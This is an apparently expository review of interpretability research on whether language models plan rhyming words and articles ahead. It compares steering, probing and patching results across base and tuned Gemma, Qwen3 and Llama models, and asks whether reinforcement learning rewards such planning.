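The regeneration rate also favours models with predictable text, because the same model writes the line and then fills in the missing word. After "enduring every", a tuned model might give "trick" a probability of 0.9, while its base model gives it 0.5. The tuned model would then regenerate the rhyme more often from the same words. Using one fixed model to complete both models' lines would remove this advantage.

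The steering results are less vulnerable to these problems. In most models, both base and tuned, the steered rhyme rate was close to the normal rate, so the state at the end of the first line seems to control the rhyme about as strongly before tuning as after.

Steering worked on the last word of the first line in all the models, but it had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In both models, steering at the line break worked in the base version as well as the tuned one. Base training must therefore have produced their line-break mechanism, though tuning may have strengthened it or made the models use it more reliably.

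In a second task with similar results, Maar and colleagues paired nouns that take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart", and steered the models at the end of a question. In all 23 models, steering shifted both the noun in the answer and the article before it. Tuned models responded more strongly than base models when either noun could plausibly answer the question, but there was no clear pattern when the question pointed to one noun.

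#### What does steering actually change?

A steering vector may change grammar without changing a planned word. Maar and colleagues tested for this possibility in Gemma3 27B with subtraction problems, such as how many of seven keys remain after someone loses four. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number.

| Original answer | Steered towards | Verb changed as intended | Number changed as intended |
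|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

When steering towards 1 succeeded, it probably changed the planned number and not just the verb, because the model never answered "1" when the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering. Steering in the other direction often changed the verb but never the number, which looks more like a change of grammar than a change of plan. Most of the successes towards 1 may also come from the keys problem, where steering produced "is" 93% of the time. If that was one of the ten test problems, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%.

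The open models' representations at the end of a line also seem less specific than Haiku's "rabbit". Steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other, changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering between rhyme families was more effective. These models may therefore determine the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and the exact word later.

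### A readable rhyme that most models don't use

Ma and Rui tested whether models use the rhyme information that a probe can find at the line break. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average, and tested them on 200 more. On general text, their probes predicted no better at that distance than guessing from token frequencies. On couplets, probes at the line break did much better, and they beat probes on the early words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme.

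The advantage of the line break over the first word of the second line grew with model size. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. It was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 (32B) and Llama 3 (70B) models.

For patching, the researchers used five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and sampled 20 completions per pair. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the line-break state at layer 33 alone produced the new rhyme 63% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. In every other model, patching the line break had little or no effect. Replacing the state at every layer at once gave the same picture:

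| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the last word of the first line show that the intervention works in all four models. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rhyme can be read from the hidden states at the line break, but the models take it from that last word. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word works in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break starts to work.

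Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, the units in an attention step that copy information between positions. Changing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Changing random sets of heads had no effect.

The gap between probing and patching matters for Li and colleagues' result. Even if an RLHF model's hidden states revealed more about later words than its base model's on the same text, the model might not use the extra information to produce those words. Ma and Rui don't say whether they used base or tuned models, so their experiment can't show whether tuning affects the gap. For Gemma-3-27B, the choice may not matter much, since Maar and colleagues could steer both the base and tuned versions at the line break.

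The patching experiment also provides little evidence about backward planning, because the prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and the score depended only on the final rhyme.

### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer evidence of backward planning over a much shorter distance. They gave tuned Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". Choosing "an" over the more common "a" depends on the word at n = 1, "accountant".

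Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". The 4B and 8B models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14B model got more than 80% of them right. In its circuits, features for the upcoming noun, such as one for accounting, activated other features that favour "an".

The researchers then set the noun features to zero, which made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to write it. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because a model that writes "a" by default can do so without planning.

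The noun features could have this effect simply because the model's representation of "accountant" resembles its representation of "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the noun features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, which means most of the influence passes through intermediate features. This is backward planning by their definition, though only one word ahead.

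#### What happens in couplets?

The same models planned much less when they completed couplets. In the larger ones, the circuits suggest that the rhyme has little effect on how the model starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark an approaching line ending cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound.

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and amplified those of a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60% for the 14B model. The words in the middle of the second line also changed, but they made the new rhyme no more likely than the original words did. The researchers therefore found forward planning without strong backward planning.

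In a minority of couplets, the researchers found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". They amplified such features while the models continued simple stories. For the 14B model, at best 10% of the continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding phrase to fit it.

#### Do the base models plan less?

Hanna and Ameisen also compared the base and tuned Qwen-3 models on two word-choice tasks. On "a" or "an", base models with at least 1.7 billion weights were slightly better than their tuned versions at choosing "an". The choice between "is" and "are" again depended on a number the model was about to write. The tuned models were much better at this task, and only they eventually chose "is" reliably.

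If post-training strengthened planning in general, tuned models should do better on both tasks. The researchers attribute the difference between the tasks to the training data. The article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises.

The verb task is still some evidence for an effect of post-training. Base models gave the correct number even after the wrong verb, so they could do the subtraction but often failed to use the result when choosing the verb. Tuning seems to have helped the larger models use it, which backward planning requires. However, this evidence is only behavioural. Hanna and Ameisen didn't build circuits for the base models or test them on couplets, so the improvement might have come from a grammatical shortcut that doesn't involve representing the coming number.

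### Why do the couplet studies disagree?

The measurements in three studies of planning conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, including Qwen3, whereas Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in Qwen3's couplets. Ma and Rui found a causally active planning site at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. Suppose a model writes most of the second line without using the rhyme, then attends to "brick", the last word of the first line, when it has to produce a rhyming word. If researchers have made the state at "brick" resemble the state at "pain", the model will rhyme with "pain" instead. Maar and colleagues count this kind of control over a later word as forward planning. Ma and Rui describe it as conditioning on the rhyme word, and look for a plan at the line break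 instead. Both studies found that models generally respond to changes at the last word, and that few respond to changes at the line break.

The tests of backward planning also differ. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so only the words of the second line can indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and keep steering towards the new rhyme while comparing the original and altered wording. If the steering is strong enough to produce the rhyme after either wording, it could hide a small effect of the wording. Their intervention may also be weaker, because their rule for identifying rhyme features misses many of them, while an average difference between two sets of lines captures more of what distinguishes the rhymes.

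However, the regeneration rate may overstate backward planning. A model could write without planning a rhyme until a rhyming word happens to fit, then end the line there. The words just before the ending would favour the rhyme even though the model hadn't chosen them for that purpose. Maar and colleagues saw models write a suitable rhyme before the line would naturally end, which fits this account. Steering did change predictions earlier in the line, but that doesn't show that the new words lead towards the rhyme.

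### Would reinforcement learning reward planning?

Ordinary next-token training already favors planning one word ahead. One of the Haiku researchers makes this point in a comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an account of the work for general readers, using the answer "An astronomer" as an example.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may add to the pressure to plan. In base training, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is penalized for that token, but the training text then supplies "an", and the model can predict "astronomer" as if it had made no mistake. In reinforcement learning on its own answers, the model has to continue from the "a" it wrote. It must either write "a astronomer" or find another word, and a lower reward for the result applies to the whole answer, including the "a". The same reasoning applies to a line of verse that leaves no room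 for a rhyme.

This pressure exists only if the mistake affects the reward. If a missed rhyme barely lowers the reward, training does little to strengthen preparation for rhymes. Reinforcement learning could also teach the model to avoid difficult endings instead of preparing for them. The intervention studies compared base models with finished tuned models or tested only one version, so they can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of imitation.
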